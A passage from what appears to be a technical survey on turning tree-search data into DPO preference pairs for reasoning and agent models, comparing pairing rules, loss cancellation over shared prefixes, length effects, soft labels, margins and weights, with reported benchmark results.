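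At each node of the training search, five hand-written heuristics propose variables, and random choices bring the list up to six. The search tries both values of each variable, simplifies the formula, and runs an ordinary solver on the result for one second. Each case then gets a reward:

$$R = \frac{\log(1+\varepsilon+u+e)}{\log(1+\varepsilon+u+e+d+c)}.$$

Here $u$ counts the variables whose values follow automatically from the split, and $e$ counts the clauses (the conditions in the formula) that the split eliminates. The solver's work is measured by $d$, the number of decisions it made, and $c$, the number of conflicts it ran into. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. If $u+e$ is 99 and $d+c$ is 0, $R$ is 1. If $u+e$ stays at 99 and $d+c$ is 900, $R$ falls to about 0.67.

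Splitting on a variable creates two cases, and the solver may have to finish both, so the variable's score combines their rewards as $R_1R_2 + R_1 + R_2$. For the same total reward, the product term favours balanced cases, so two rewards of 0.6 score 1.56, while rewards of 0.9 and 0.3 score 1.47. The variable with the highest score becomes the preferred choice, and the one with the lowest becomes the negative. Another model writes a short justification for each without being told which is preferred. The final dataset has 9,012 pairs from 60 formulas.

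On 100 competition formulas, the untrained model solved 46 at least once in five attempts. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 51, and DPO raised it to 53. Erata and colleagues consider the gain from DPO too small to be conclusive on its own and give more weight to the average per attempt, which rose from 46.0 to 47.4. The best hand-written heuristic also solved 53 in five attempts, and it averaged 51.6 per attempt.

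DPO without the fine-tuning stage achieved almost nothing. The model solved 47 formulas in five attempts, and its average per attempt dropped from 42.8 to 41.8. Erata and colleagues explain that DPO reweights choices the model already makes and does not give it new abilities. The siblings came from heuristics and random draws, which may also have contributed, since many of the negatives may have been choices the policy would never have made.

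Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring siblings also exaggerates the difference between them. If five siblings all have a true success rate of 0.5 and each is scored with eight rollouts, the best and worst scores will differ by about 0.4 on average through chance alone. With three siblings, the average gap is about 0.3. A wide gap between the top and bottom siblings is therefore weaker evidence of a real difference than the same gap between two siblings chosen in advance.

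### Every pair above a margin

Keeping only one pair per parent leaves the middle children unused. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Self-Improvement of LLMs via MCTS*, keep every pair of children of the same parent whose $Q$ values differ by more than a margin $\tau$. They rejected the simpler rule of pairing a child that led to a right answer with one that led to a wrong answer, because many nodes never reach an answer and the same node can lead to a right or a wrong answer by chance. They also add pairs of complete solutions that differ in value by more than $\tau$ and may have no shared prefix. With $\tau = 1$, the trees for Mistral-7B gave 47,000 sibling pairs and 59,000 pairs of complete solutions.

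Their method, AlphaLLM-CPL, trains on these pairs in a planned order, or curriculum. Before each pass over the data, every pair gets the weight

$$w = r_g + \alpha\, p_g, \qquad p_g = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)}.$$

The reward gap $r_g$ is the difference between the total rewards that a reward model gives to the two branches. The prediction gap $p_g$ measures how strongly the current policy already favours the preferred branch. Wang and colleagues scale both gaps to between 0 and 1 and set $\alpha$ to 0.5. They then train on the top pair from every problem, followed by the second pair from every problem, so that no single problem dominates the early updates. The order changes between passes because updating the policy changes $p_g$.

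Training runs from easy pairs to hard ones, starting with those that have a wide reward gap and a winner the policy already prefers. This is nearly the opposite of DPO's own weighting, which gives the largest updates to pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. Wang and colleagues argue that the easy pairs give a clearer signal. In their tests, ordering by reward gap alone worked better than ordering by prediction gap alone, and combining the two worked best.

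They also ran the MCTS-DPO rule on the same tasks:

| Training after search | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | Llama 3 8B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the best solutions only | 46.7 | 26.5 | 31.0 |
| Then DPO on highest against lowest $Q$ | 53.9 | 31.7 | 31.4 |
| Then DPO on all pairs above the margin, shuffled | 54.8 | 32.4 | 32.2 |
| The same pairs in curriculum order, two passes | 57.3 | 36.5 | 33.1 |

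Replacing the extremes with all pairs above the margin raised accuracy by less than a point in each case, even though the larger set also included complete solutions. On GSM8K, most of the advantage came from the curriculum and the second pass. A second pass over shuffled pairs lowered accuracy for all three models. All the figures are somewhat high because they come from the best of many saved checkpoints, and differences of less than a point may not be meaningful.

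### Negatives with more evidence against them

A low score from one or two rollouts is a poor reason to call a step bad. FastMCTS builds this caution into its pairing rule. Li and colleagues assume that every step of a solution with a correct ending is correct, but that a wrong ending does not condemn every step before it. For each parent in the tree, they proceed as follows:

1. If a child has been through several simulations and all of them failed, treat it as a low-quality node. Make a step pair from it and a sibling that has led to a correct answer.
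2. If the children have led to both right and wrong answers but have had only one simulation each, make a branch pair.
3. Stop at five pairs per problem.

The second rule is needed because one failed attempt shows that something in the branch went wrong, but not where. It is therefore safe to label the whole branch as worse, but not its first step alone. Repeated failure makes it more likely that the first step is at fault, though this test is less strict than it sounds, since a step with a true success rate of 0.3 still fails four times in a row 24% of the time.

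Li and colleagues built the trees with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained a 7-billion-parameter one, so the negatives are the larger model's mistakes. Their two problem sets yielded 152,000 and 215,000 pairs. After supervised fine-tuning on the trees' correct solutions, DPO raised the average score over eight English-language benchmarks from 55.6 to 56.6. The score on SAT mathematics (part of the American college entrance test) rose by 3.9 points, while the score on AMC23, a set of competition problems, fell by 2.5. On two Chinese benchmarks, one score did not change and the other rose by half a point.

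Sibling pairs for agents need more machinery. To try a second continuation of a text, a program only has to reuse the text. An agent's actions change the system it works in, and a booking from the first attempt will still be there on the second unless something removes it. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Davinci-Tool*, therefore generate simulated environments whose state a program can save and restore. Their collection procedure has four steps:

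1. The policy attempts the task once, always taking its most probable action. Up to ten decisions along this run become forks.
2. At each fork, the program restores the saved state and samples two alternative decisions, which makes three with the original.
3. The policy completes the task from each alternative, again taking the most probable action every time. A program then checks the result against every requirement of the task.
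4. If one decision led to success and another to failure, one such pair goes into the training data. Only the two diverging turns enter the loss.

Forks do not branch further, so a task needs at most 21 complete runs, the original plus two for each of ten forks. The method uses no judge model or running averages. Each decision is around 70 tokens long, and the shared contexts average about 3,340 tokens.

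A drawback is that many forks yield no pairs, because their decisions all succeed or all fail. If each of the three decisions succeeded independently with probability 0.5, 75% of forks would have a mixed result. At 0.9 the share would drop to 27%, so the supply of pairs shrinks as the policy improves. Each label also depends on a single continuation, so a sound decision is labeled a negative if the policy mishandles a later step.

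Yuan and colleagues started from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had already fine-tuned on 30,395 verified demonstrations. They then added 1,150 preference pairs:

| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 52.4 | 85.1 | 88.2 |
| BFCL v4 multi-turn (function calls) | 30.4 | 60.6 | 62.8 |
| MCP-Atlas (varied tools) | 16.9 | 52.8 | 56.2 |

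Most of the improvement came from the demonstrations, but gains of 3.1, 2.2 and 3.4 points from so few preference pairs are respectable. The gains were uneven, with all of the improvement on τ²-bench coming from its retail tasks while the telecom score stayed at 96.5. On BFCL, the score rose by 8 points on tasks where the user leaves out necessary information, but fell by 1.5 on tasks where a necessary function is missing. The 3.4-point gain on MCP-Atlas amounts to three more solved tasks out of 89.

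### The same three siblings under each rule

The example of summing 1 to 100 illustrates the differences. Its siblings A, B and C have utilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. Suppose the selected path runs through A, a checker rejects C, and all four simulations from C failed, while A and B have both led to correct answers.

| Rule | Pairs | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | A over B, A over C | B over C |
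| BFS-Prover | A over C | B, which is legal but unused |
| MCTS-DPO | A over C | B, or all three if the rule picks another parent at this depth |
| Learning How to Cube | A over C | B |
| AlphaLLM-CPL, with a margin of 0.4 | A over C, B over C | A over B, a gap of only 0.3 |
| FastMCTS | A over C or B over C | A over B, since both have succeeded |
| Davinci-Tool | A over C or B over C | A over B, and whichever of the two pairs it does not keep |

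Every rule can produce A over C, but only CPO trains the policy to prefer A to B. AlphaLLM-CPL would also include that pair if its margin were lowered to 0.2. If the utilities are treated as total rewards and the gaps are scaled from 0 (smallest) to 1 (largest), the curriculum weights at the start of training would be 1.0 for A over C, 0.8 for B over C and 0.5 for A over B, so the closest comparison would come last.

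Small changes in the search alter these lists. If the policy got the multiplication wrong after A and the selected path ran through B instead, CPO would produce the pair B over A and train against the better method. If C succeeded once in ten simulations, FastMCTS would no longer count it as a low-quality node, and the parent would yield no pair, even though A succeeds nine times as often.

A fourth sibling, D, might repeat A's idea in different words. The best-against-worst rules would ignore either A or D, which would lose little information. Davinci-Tool removes duplicate decisions before pairing, but its check deals with transient differences such as identifiers and may not catch a paraphrase. CPO would make D a negative, and the policy would learn to avoid a correct step because of its wording. Such repeats are probably common in CPO's trees, which hold ten samples per parent. For most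 datasets, these are drawn at a low temperature, which makes them more alike.

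## What the loss learns from branches with a shared beginning

Once a pairing rule has chosen two branches, the DPO loss compares their token probabilities. Two branches from the same tree begin with the same tokens, which cancel out in the loss.

### Why the prefix cancels

Let $h$ be the shared prefix that follows the problem $x$, and let $z_w$ and $z_l$ be what the preferred and rejected branches add to it. Because token probabilities multiply, the log-probability of a whole path is a sum of two terms:

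$$\log \pi(h, z \mid x) = \log \pi(h \mid x) + \log \pi(z \mid x, h).$$

The same holds for the reference policy. Write $\rho$ for the log of the ratio between the policy's and the reference policy's probability. The margin, which is the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, is then

$$m = \beta\big[\rho(h) + \rho(z_w)\big] - \beta\big[\rho(h) + \rho(z_l)\big] = \beta\big[\rho(z_w) - \rho(z_l)\big].$$

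In the example of summing 1 to 100, the prefix is the line that writes out the sum. Suppose training has given A's remainder a log-ratio of 0.4 and C's remainder a log-ratio of −0.6, with $\beta = 0.5$.

| Log-ratio of the prefix | Whole path through A | Whole path through C | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.5 |
| −5.0 | −4.6 | −5.6 | 0.5 |

In the last row the policy has almost stopped writing the prefix, yet the loss is 0.47, the same as in the other two. The prefix also disappears from the gradient, which determines how training changes the model:

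$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(z_w \mid x, h) - \nabla \log \pi(z_l \mid x, h)\big].$$

The gradient of $\log \pi(h \mid x)$ would appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it would cancel. The factor $\sigma(-m)$, which scales the update, depends only on the margin, where the prefix also cancels. The prefix matters only as context for the probabilities of the two remainders.

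Zhang, Du and colleagues, who introduced CPO, give an example with two paths. One computes 5 + 4 = 9 and then 9 + 2 = 11. The other is identical except that it ends in 15, so the loss trains only the last number.

A pair of whole paths therefore trains the same tokens as a pair of branches that starts where the paths fork. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025), a project on training reasoning models with tree-search data, masks the shared tokens in the loss. With plain DPO, this masking does not change the gradient.

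### What trains the prefix

The pair A over C gives no information about whether writing out the sum was a good first step. Only a pair that forks earlier can provide it, such as one that ranks writing out the sum above adding the numbers one at a time from the left. CPO supplies such pairs at every parent on its selected path, and MCTS-DPO takes one at each depth. If a pairing rule discards the early forks, the early steps get no direct training, no matter how many pairs come from deeper in the tree. Their probabilities can still drift, because every update changes weights that the model uses for all its tokens.

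In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) train models to extract structured records from text, where a good and a bad record may differ in only a few tokens. They point out that if the model assigns low probability to a correct token before the first difference, DPO does nothing to raise it. They add a term that raises the probability of preferred tokens in which the model has low confidence, including those in the shared part.

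The cancellation is also useful because it keeps a bad ending from counting against the good steps before it. Losses without pairs, such as KTO, lack this protection. KTO trains on single examples marked desirable or undesirable, so if every step inherits the outcome of its run, the same click on the same page can be marked desirable in one run and undesirable in another. *TGPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports rates of 39% and 27% for such conflicts in two sets of web-agent runs.

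They then merged the runs into trees and labelled single steps for KTO. Success rose from 27.1% to 34.4% on 300 tasks from real websites, and from 72.9% to 77.6% on 50 shopping tasks. The step labels also rewarded progress and penalised repeated actions, so removing the conflicts may explain only part of the gain.

### Step pairs and branch pairs

A step pair and a branch pair from the same fork treat the prefix alike, but only the branch pair trains on the text after the diverging step. If A's step takes 40 tokens and the rest of its solution takes 160, the step pair trains on 40 tokens on A's side, while the branch pair trains on 200, 80% of which come after that step.

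The step pair concentrates the update on the decision, but its label is only as accurate as the rollout estimates behind it. The step pair also leaves the continuation untrained, so the policy may learn to choose A more often and still get 50 × 101 wrong.

A branch pair's label is more reliable if a program has checked both endings, as in FastMCTS. Training also covers later mistakes, which helps when the decisive error came well after the fork. But the loss applies the label to every token after the fork, including tokens that didn't affect the outcome. If both branches in the pair A over B end with the correct answer, 5050, the loss raises the probability of that answer after A and lowers it after B.

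These two updates need not cancel, even though the words are the same. Fodeh and colleagues explain that identical tokens after the first difference have different contexts, so their gradients differ. In their two datasets, the tokens that decide whether a record is correct make up only 20% and 13% of the text on average, so much of the update can go to field names and punctuation. Their pairs come from edited records, but the same algebra applies to branches.

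Much of an agent's continuation may consist of routine turns. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) finds that in reinforcement learning on whole agent runs, these turns add noise to the gradient but no expected signal. A pair of branches that forks early in a long task has a similar problem, since it includes all the routine turns that follow.

Without a search tree, step pairs take a lot of work to make. In Step-DPO, an earlier method for mathematics described in *GAW-PO* (2026), a person or a strong judge model has to find the first wrong step in a solution, and the policy then has to generate new continuations from just before it. A search tree already contains the alternatives, although we still need their scores to tell which one is better.

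Some designs fall between the two kinds of pair. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) trains agents to obey rules about which tools they may call. It cuts each rejected run right after the first turn with a forbidden call, so nothing after the violation counts as bad behaviour. The preferred run stays whole, and an extra supervised term trains the model to reproduce it, including any part the two runs share.

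*Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses groups of actions that together complete a subtask. An agent fetching an apple from a fridge has to walk to the fridge, open it and take the apple, and no single action shows the value of the whole sequence. A language model divides an expert's run into such groups. For each group, the policy generates an alternative with the same number of actions, and five rollouts estimate the value of the state that each group reaches.

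### Does the unit of comparison matter in practice?

Zhang, Du and colleagues compared CPO's step pairs with pairs of whole paths, a variant they call full-path preference optimization (FPO). On Bamboogle, FPO's accuracy was 4.6% lower (relative), a difference of about two questions. They say FPO did worse than supervised fine-tuning without negatives, but the two scores they report are about equal.

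Their explanation is that the gradient from a whole-path pair cancels on the tokens both paths share. Paths from the same tree overlap more than independently written answers do, and on Bamboogle the shared prefix made up 28% of their length. CPO also has a pair at each earlier step, so those tokens still receive a gradient.

This explanation is incomplete. A step pair does not train its own prefix either, so CPO's advantage must come from having pairs at every fork. Whole-path pairs that fork early would also train the early steps. And if 28% of the text cancels, much of the remaining 72% is continuation that may have had little to do with the outcome. The lower accuracy could come from missing forks, misplaced credit or chance. Using CPO's forks and adding only the continuations would separate the effect of missing forks from that of misplaced credit.

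Gao and colleagues compare methods on more tasks: simulated housework, online shopping and database queries. One baseline, ETO, compares whole runs. Another, IPR, forks from the expert's run at each step and compares everything after the fork. Its pairs are therefore branch pairs, although Gao and colleagues call the method "step-level".

| Training | 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model | 7-billion-parameter Qwen model |
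|---|---|---|
| ETO (whole runs) | 55.4 | 63.5 |
| IPR (branch pairs from every step) | 55.5 | 63.8 |
| Whole runs, branches and action groups combined | 59.4 | 67.3 |

The scores are averages over the three benchmarks and three training runs. ETO and IPR differ by less than the variation between runs, so adding forks at every step brought no clear gain here. The combined method did better, and removing the action groups lowered its scores more than removing either other kind of pair. It also trains on easy groups before hard ones. Without that order, the larger model lost 2.5 points, so the choice of unit explains only part of the lead. Neither study compares step pairs and branch pairs from the same forks, so the choice between them rests largely on argument.

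### Branches of unequal length

*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) writes the DPO margin as a difference between two sums over tokens, with the same $\beta$ applied to every token. The branch with more tokens has more terms in its sum, so differences unrelated to quality can change the margin.

Suppose the preferred branch has 50 tokens after the fork and the rejected one has 200. If training makes every token in both branches about 1% less likely, each token's log-ratio is about −0.01. The sums are then −0.5 and −2.0, so with $\beta = 0.5$ the margin is 0.75. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.39, although the policy has learned nothing about which branch is better. If the lengths were swapped, the same change would raise the loss to 1.14.

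Failed agent runs can be much longer than successful ones, for example when an agent repeats itself until it runs out of steps. Step pairs limit this difference in length because a single step is usually short, and MCTS-DPO caps it at 64 tokens. Gao and colleagues limit it too by comparing groups with the same number of actions, although these groups can still differ in tokens.

The loss can also divide each branch's log-probability by its length. Fodeh and colleagues divide by a weighted count of tokens, because the records in one of their datasets range from 35 to 1,140 tokens. But when whole paths are averaged this way, the shared prefix no longer cancels. Suppose the prefix has 100 tokens, the preferred path has 150 in total, and the rejected path has 300. Each prefix token then has a weight of 1/150 in the preferred path and 1/300 in the rejected one. The difference is 1/300, so training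 raises the probability of each prefix token with half the weight it gives to a token of the preferred ending. If the preferred path were the longer one, training would lower the prefix's probability instead. With this loss, masking the prefix as *Marco-o1 v2* does would change the result.

### Log-ratios as advantages

The margin compares two sums, and nothing in it shows which tokens earned the difference. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, give each token's term a meaning. They treat writing as a series of decisions in which the state $s$ is the text so far, the action $a$ is the next token, and every token may earn a reward $r(s,a)$. Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model applied to the total reward of each text. Let $V^*(s)$ be the value of a state under the ideal policy, including the penalty for diverging from the reference policy, and let $s'$ be the state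 after the token. Then

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s).$$

The right-hand side is the token's *advantage*, its reward plus the change it makes to the value of what follows. A mistake has a negative advantage, so the ideal policy makes it less likely than the reference policy does. If the policy has learned the right reward, its log-ratios show where a branch went wrong, even though the labels covered only whole branches.

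Adding these terms along a branch cancels the values in the middle, leaving the total reward plus $V^*$ at the end minus $V^*$ at the start. The derivation assumes that both texts start from the same state, so the starting values cancel between them, and that both are finished, so $V^*$ is zero at the end. Siblings always meet the first condition. Branch pairs meet the second if both branches run to the end, but step pairs stop partway through a solution, where the value is usually not zero.

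For a step pair, the ideal margin is therefore a difference in prospects:

$$\big[R_w + V^*(s_w)\big] - \big[R_l + V^*(s_l)\big],$$

where $R$ is the reward earned within a step and $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the states after the two steps. Unlike a rollout score, $V^*$ measures prospects under an ideal policy that would also continue better. If a correct final answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the formulas give

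$$V^*(s) = \beta \log\big(1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}\big),$$

where $p$ is the reference policy's success rate from $s$. Take A and C with success rates of 0.9 and 0.1. Their values differ by 0.71 when $\beta$ is 0.5, and by only 0.22 when $\beta$ is 0.1, because a policy that is freer to change can recover from C most of the time. The gap in success rates is 0.8 in both cases. Training on that larger gap makes sense if the continuation will stay as it is, and a step pair does nothing directly to improve it.

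Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues prove that DPO can represent any reward of this kind, up to changes that don't affect the preferences or the optimal policy, but a given dataset may not be enough to identify that reward. For example, a log-ratio of 2 on one token adds as much to the margin as a log-ratio of 0.02 on each of 100 tokens. A single pair is not enough to distinguish these cases, but pairs that fork at different points can help.

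Their evidence that DPO assigns credit correctly is a handful of examples. In one, they changed a correct summary of a post about a job offer to give the wrong salary and the wrong kind of position. A trained model with 2.8 billion parameters gave low implicit rewards to the wrong words and similar rewards to most of the others. They also searched for more probable summaries by keeping five candidates at each token. This raised the win rate by 10–15%, as the theory suggests, but with more candidates the summaries grew much longer and the win rate fell.

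*TokenRatio* criticises the usual token-level versions of DPO because they split up a comparison between whole texts, leaving implicit whether the policy makes the best choice after each prefix. It starts instead from a Bradley-Terry comparison between possible next tokens after the same prefix, although its data still compare whole texts. Siblings in a search tree directly provide comparisons after the same prefix, but between whole steps rather than single tokens.

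## Putting graded labels into the loss

A search tree can give siblings A, B and C utilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, but plain DPO receives only their order. To see what this loses, let $\Delta u$ be the utility gap in a pair, and let

$$h = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

be the shift, which measures how far training has moved the log of the two branches' probability ratio. The margin in the DPO loss is $\beta h$. In the ideal policy, $h$ equals $\Delta u/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.5$, that is 1.6 for A over C, 1.0 for B over C and 0.6 for A over B.

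### Why binary labels have no finite optimum

The DPO loss on a pair is $-\log \sigma(\beta h)$, which keeps falling as $h$ grows. For A over C it takes these values:

| Shift | Loss | Probability of A relative to C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference policy) | 0.69 | 0.4 to 1 |
| 1.6 (ideal policy) | 0.37 | 2 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 59 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 8,800 to 1 |

The loss does not stop training at the ideal policy. A over B has the same loss as the other pair at every shift, although its ideal shift is much smaller. How far each pair moves therefore depends on the learning rate, the number of updates and the other pairs in the data.

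Human raters partly solve this problem by disagreeing. If a share $q$ of them prefer A to C, the average loss is $-q \log \sigma(\beta h) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-\beta h)$, which is lowest at

$$h^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) states the same result as a rule for the ideal policy's probability ratios. At $\beta = 0.5$, the best shift is 1.6 if 69% of raters prefer A, 4.4 if 90% do and 9.2 if 99% do. A search tree usually labels a pair once, in favour of the branch with the higher score, so $q$ is 1 and the best shift is infinite.

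The KL penalty in DPO's derivation does not prevent this. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a general objective that maximises the average of some function $\Psi(q)$ of the preference probability $q$, minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, DPO corresponds to $\Psi(q) = \log(q/(1-q))$. This $\Psi(q)$ is 2.2 at $q = 0.9$, 6.9 at $q = 0.999$ and infinite at $q = 1$, where no finite penalty can balance it.

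Identity preference optimization (IPO), a 2023 alternative, uses $\Psi(q) = q$, which never exceeds 1. Its loss on a pair is

$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2,$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty, as $\beta$ does in DPO. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that the square keeps the policy's probability ratios near those of the reference policy, while DPO can converge to a policy that always takes the same action.

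IPO makes the optimum finite but still does not use the utility gap. With $\tau = 0.5$, the target shift is 1 for each of the three pairs. The three shifts cannot all equal 1, because the shifts for A over B and B over C must add up to the shift for A over C. The loss is lowest when they are 0.67, 0.67 and 1.33. This places B halfway between A and C, although its utility is closer to A's.

Chen, Yang and colleagues show that DPO can overshoot, leaving a model almost certain about comparisons that have no clear winner. They trained a 7-billion-parameter translation model on pairs made from the best and worst of 32 translations of each sentence, then measured its margins on new pairs of almost equal quality, where the margin should be near zero. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margins averaged 0.7 but had a standard deviation of 13.2.

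### Soft targets

The most direct remedy replaces the binary label with a probability calculated from the utilities:

$$q = \sigma(\gamma\,\Delta u), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -q\log\sigma(\beta h) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-\beta h).$$

The constant $\gamma$ converts utilities into the units of the Bradley-Terry model and is unrelated to the discount factor in tree search. The loss is lowest when $\beta h = \gamma\,\Delta u$, so the best shift is $h = \gamma\,\Delta u/\beta$. Setting $\gamma = 1$ recovers the ideal policy exactly.

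| Pair | Utility gap | Label, γ = 1 | Best shift, γ = 1 | Label, γ = 5 | Best shift, γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.6 | 0.82 | 3 |
| B over C | 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 5 |
| A over C | 0.8 | 0.69 | 1.6 | 0.98 | 8 |

These targets, unlike IPO's, are consistent with one another. The shifts for A over B and B over C add up to the shift for A over C, so one policy can meet all three targets.

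The choice of $\gamma$ matters most when utilities are success rates. The widest possible gap is then 1, between a step that always succeeds and one that always fails. With $\gamma = 1$, even that pair gets a label of only $\sigma(1)$, or 0.73. At $\beta = 0.5$, this label shifts the log of the good-to-bad probability ratio by 2 at the optimum, which multiplies the ratio by 7.4. If the reference policy takes the bad step 20 times as often as the good one, the optimal trained policy will still take it 2.7 times as often.

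Raising $\gamma$ to 5 has the same effect on the optimum as lowering $\beta$ to 0.1, but the updates differ in size. For A over C, the first gradient is about 13 times larger with the higher $\gamma$, although optimizers such as Adam cancel much of a uniform difference in scale. A very large $\gamma$ makes the labels effectively binary, and a $\gamma$ of zero leaves the policy at the reference.

Graded labels also flatten the training curve. With $\gamma = 1$, the loss on A over C starts at 0.69 and can fall only to 0.62, and the loss on A over B can fall only to 0.68, so an almost flat curve is not evidence that training has failed.

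Nvidia's reward-aware preference optimization (2024) uses the same idea with scores from a reward model, matching the gap in implicit rewards to a scaled gap in those scores. In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) group it with IPO as a response to DPO's tendency to overfit.

### Visit counts as soft labels

MCTS-DPO also softens its labels, but it uses visit counts instead of utilities. Xie and colleagues begin with conservative DPO, which assumes that a fixed share of labels are wrong, and calculate that share separately for each pair:

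$$\alpha = \frac{1}{N_w/N_l + 1} = \frac{N_l}{N_w + N_l}.$$

Here $N_w$ and $N_l$ are the visits to the preferred and rejected steps. The label becomes $1-\alpha$, the preferred step's share of the visits. Substituting this into the formula for the best shift gives

$$h^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{N_w}{N_l}.$$

If the search visited A eight times and C once, the label is 0.89 and the best shift is 4.2. The trained policy would then take A 26 times as often as C, whereas the ideal policy would take it twice as often. Visit counts depend on the searching policy as well as utility, because the PUCT rule favours steps that are probable under that policy. Since $h$ is measured from the reference policy, the optimum includes that preference twice when the searching policy resembles the reference.

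The formula can even reverse a label. $Q$ values decide which step is preferred, but a probable step with a low $Q$ may have more visits than an improbable step with a high one. If the preferred step has one visit and the rejected step has three, the label is 0.25, and the loss is lowest when training moves the policy towards the rejected step. Such counts are possible with only five search iterations per step. Smoothing by visits weakens an uncertain preference without reversing it only if the preferred step has at least as many visits as the rejected one.

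### Margins

Offset DPO keeps the binary label but subtracts an amount $\delta$ that reflects the strength of the preference:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\beta h - \delta).$$

The preferred branch's scaled lead, $\beta h$, must now reach $\delta$ before the loss falls to 0.69, its value at the start of ordinary DPO. The gradient is proportional to $\sigma(\delta - \beta h)$, so a larger offset keeps a pair's gradient large for longer. There is still no finite $h$ that minimizes the loss, because the loss falls whenever $h$ rises.

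If training on each pair stops when this factor reaches 0.1, plain DPO gives every pair a shift of 4.4. With offsets equal to the utility gaps, the shift is 6.0 for A over C and 5.0 for A over B. These shifts differ by 1.0, as do their ideal values of 1.6 and 0.6, but each is 4.4 too large. A margin therefore preserves some information about the grades if training stops early, but it does not determine when to stop.

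*SPPD* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies a margin to step pairs from a tree. The margin is $\gamma\,(V_w - V_l)$, where $V_w$ and $V_l$ are a process reward model's scores for the states after the two steps. SPPD derives it from the token-level theory of DPO, in which a log-ratio equals the immediate reward plus the change in future value. Subtracting the difference in future value leaves the difference in immediate reward, to which SPPD applies the Bradley-Terry model.

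SPPD's labels don't fit this derivation well. In a mathematics problem, two unfinished steps usually both have an immediate reward of zero, so the theory predicts a 50% preference. With 50% labels and $\gamma = 1$, the SPPD loss would be lowest at the ideal policy, where $\beta h$ equals the value gap. But SPPD's labels always favor the step with the higher score, so training pushes $\beta h$ past the value gap.

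Yi and colleagues sampled 64 paths for each of 10,000 problems, with two branches at each node. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.5. Of the three example pairs, only A over C passes this filter. With their $\beta$ of 0.1 and a $\gamma$ of 1, that pair's shift has to reach 8 before the gradient factor falls to one half.

They compared three versions of the loss:

| Margin | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B, MATH500 | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K |
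|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 89.4 | 48.8 | 83.2 |
| Same for every pair | 70.1 | 89.5 | 49.2 | 83.5 |
| Based on the score gap | 71.0 | 89.8 | 51.2 | 84.8 |

The graded margin did best in all four columns, but the advantage is small. On the 500 problems in MATH500, it beat the fixed margin by 0.9 points for Qwen and 2.0 for Llama, or about 5 and 10 problems. Qwen's MATH500 score rose from 68.2 before step training to 71.0, and about half of that rise came from step pairs without any margin. The filter also limits the comparison, because every remaining gap lies between 0.5 and 1 and the largest margin is therefore at most twice the smallest.

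A second round with new trees raised the Qwen model to 72.2 on MATH500. Yi and colleagues found that very large and very small values of $\gamma$ gave worse results. They prove that training on every step of a path is equivalent to an on-policy policy-gradient method, but only for a reward that is a ratio of probabilities. Because that reward does not depend on whether the answer is correct, the proof is weak support for the method.

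### Weights

TGPO, the web-agent method of Chen, Zhao and colleagues, multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by

$$w = \frac{\lvert r_w - r_l \rvert}{\text{standard deviation of the rewards at that state}}.$$

The rewards come from a tree of merged runs. An action earns 1 for having its intended effect and 1 for a valid format, and it loses 1 if it returns the agent to an earlier state. A progress term divides the fewest steps the task could take by the total of the steps taken so far and the fewest still needed. If a task needs at least eight steps and an action leaves the agent on course to finish in ten in total, this term is 0.8. Chen, Zhao and colleagues multiply it by between 2 and 5.

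A weight changes how fast a pair trains but leaves its optimum where it was. The derivative of $-w\log\sigma(\beta h)$ with respect to $h$ is $-w\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$, which is negative for every finite $h$ if $w$ is positive. For a single consistent pair, the best shift is therefore infinite, as in plain DPO. Even the effect on speed fades. If small gradient steps could change the margin $m = \beta h$ freely, then after time $t$ it would satisfy

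$$m + e^m = 1 + cwt$$

for some constant $c$. Late in training, $m$ grows like the logarithm of $wt$, so doubling the weight adds only about 0.7 to the margin.

Weights affect the optimum when labels conflict. Suppose one tree ranks A over C with weight 0.8 and another ranks C over A with weight 0.1. The combined loss is lowest when A's margin over C is $\log 8$, or about 2.1, so A ranks above C but the margin stays finite.

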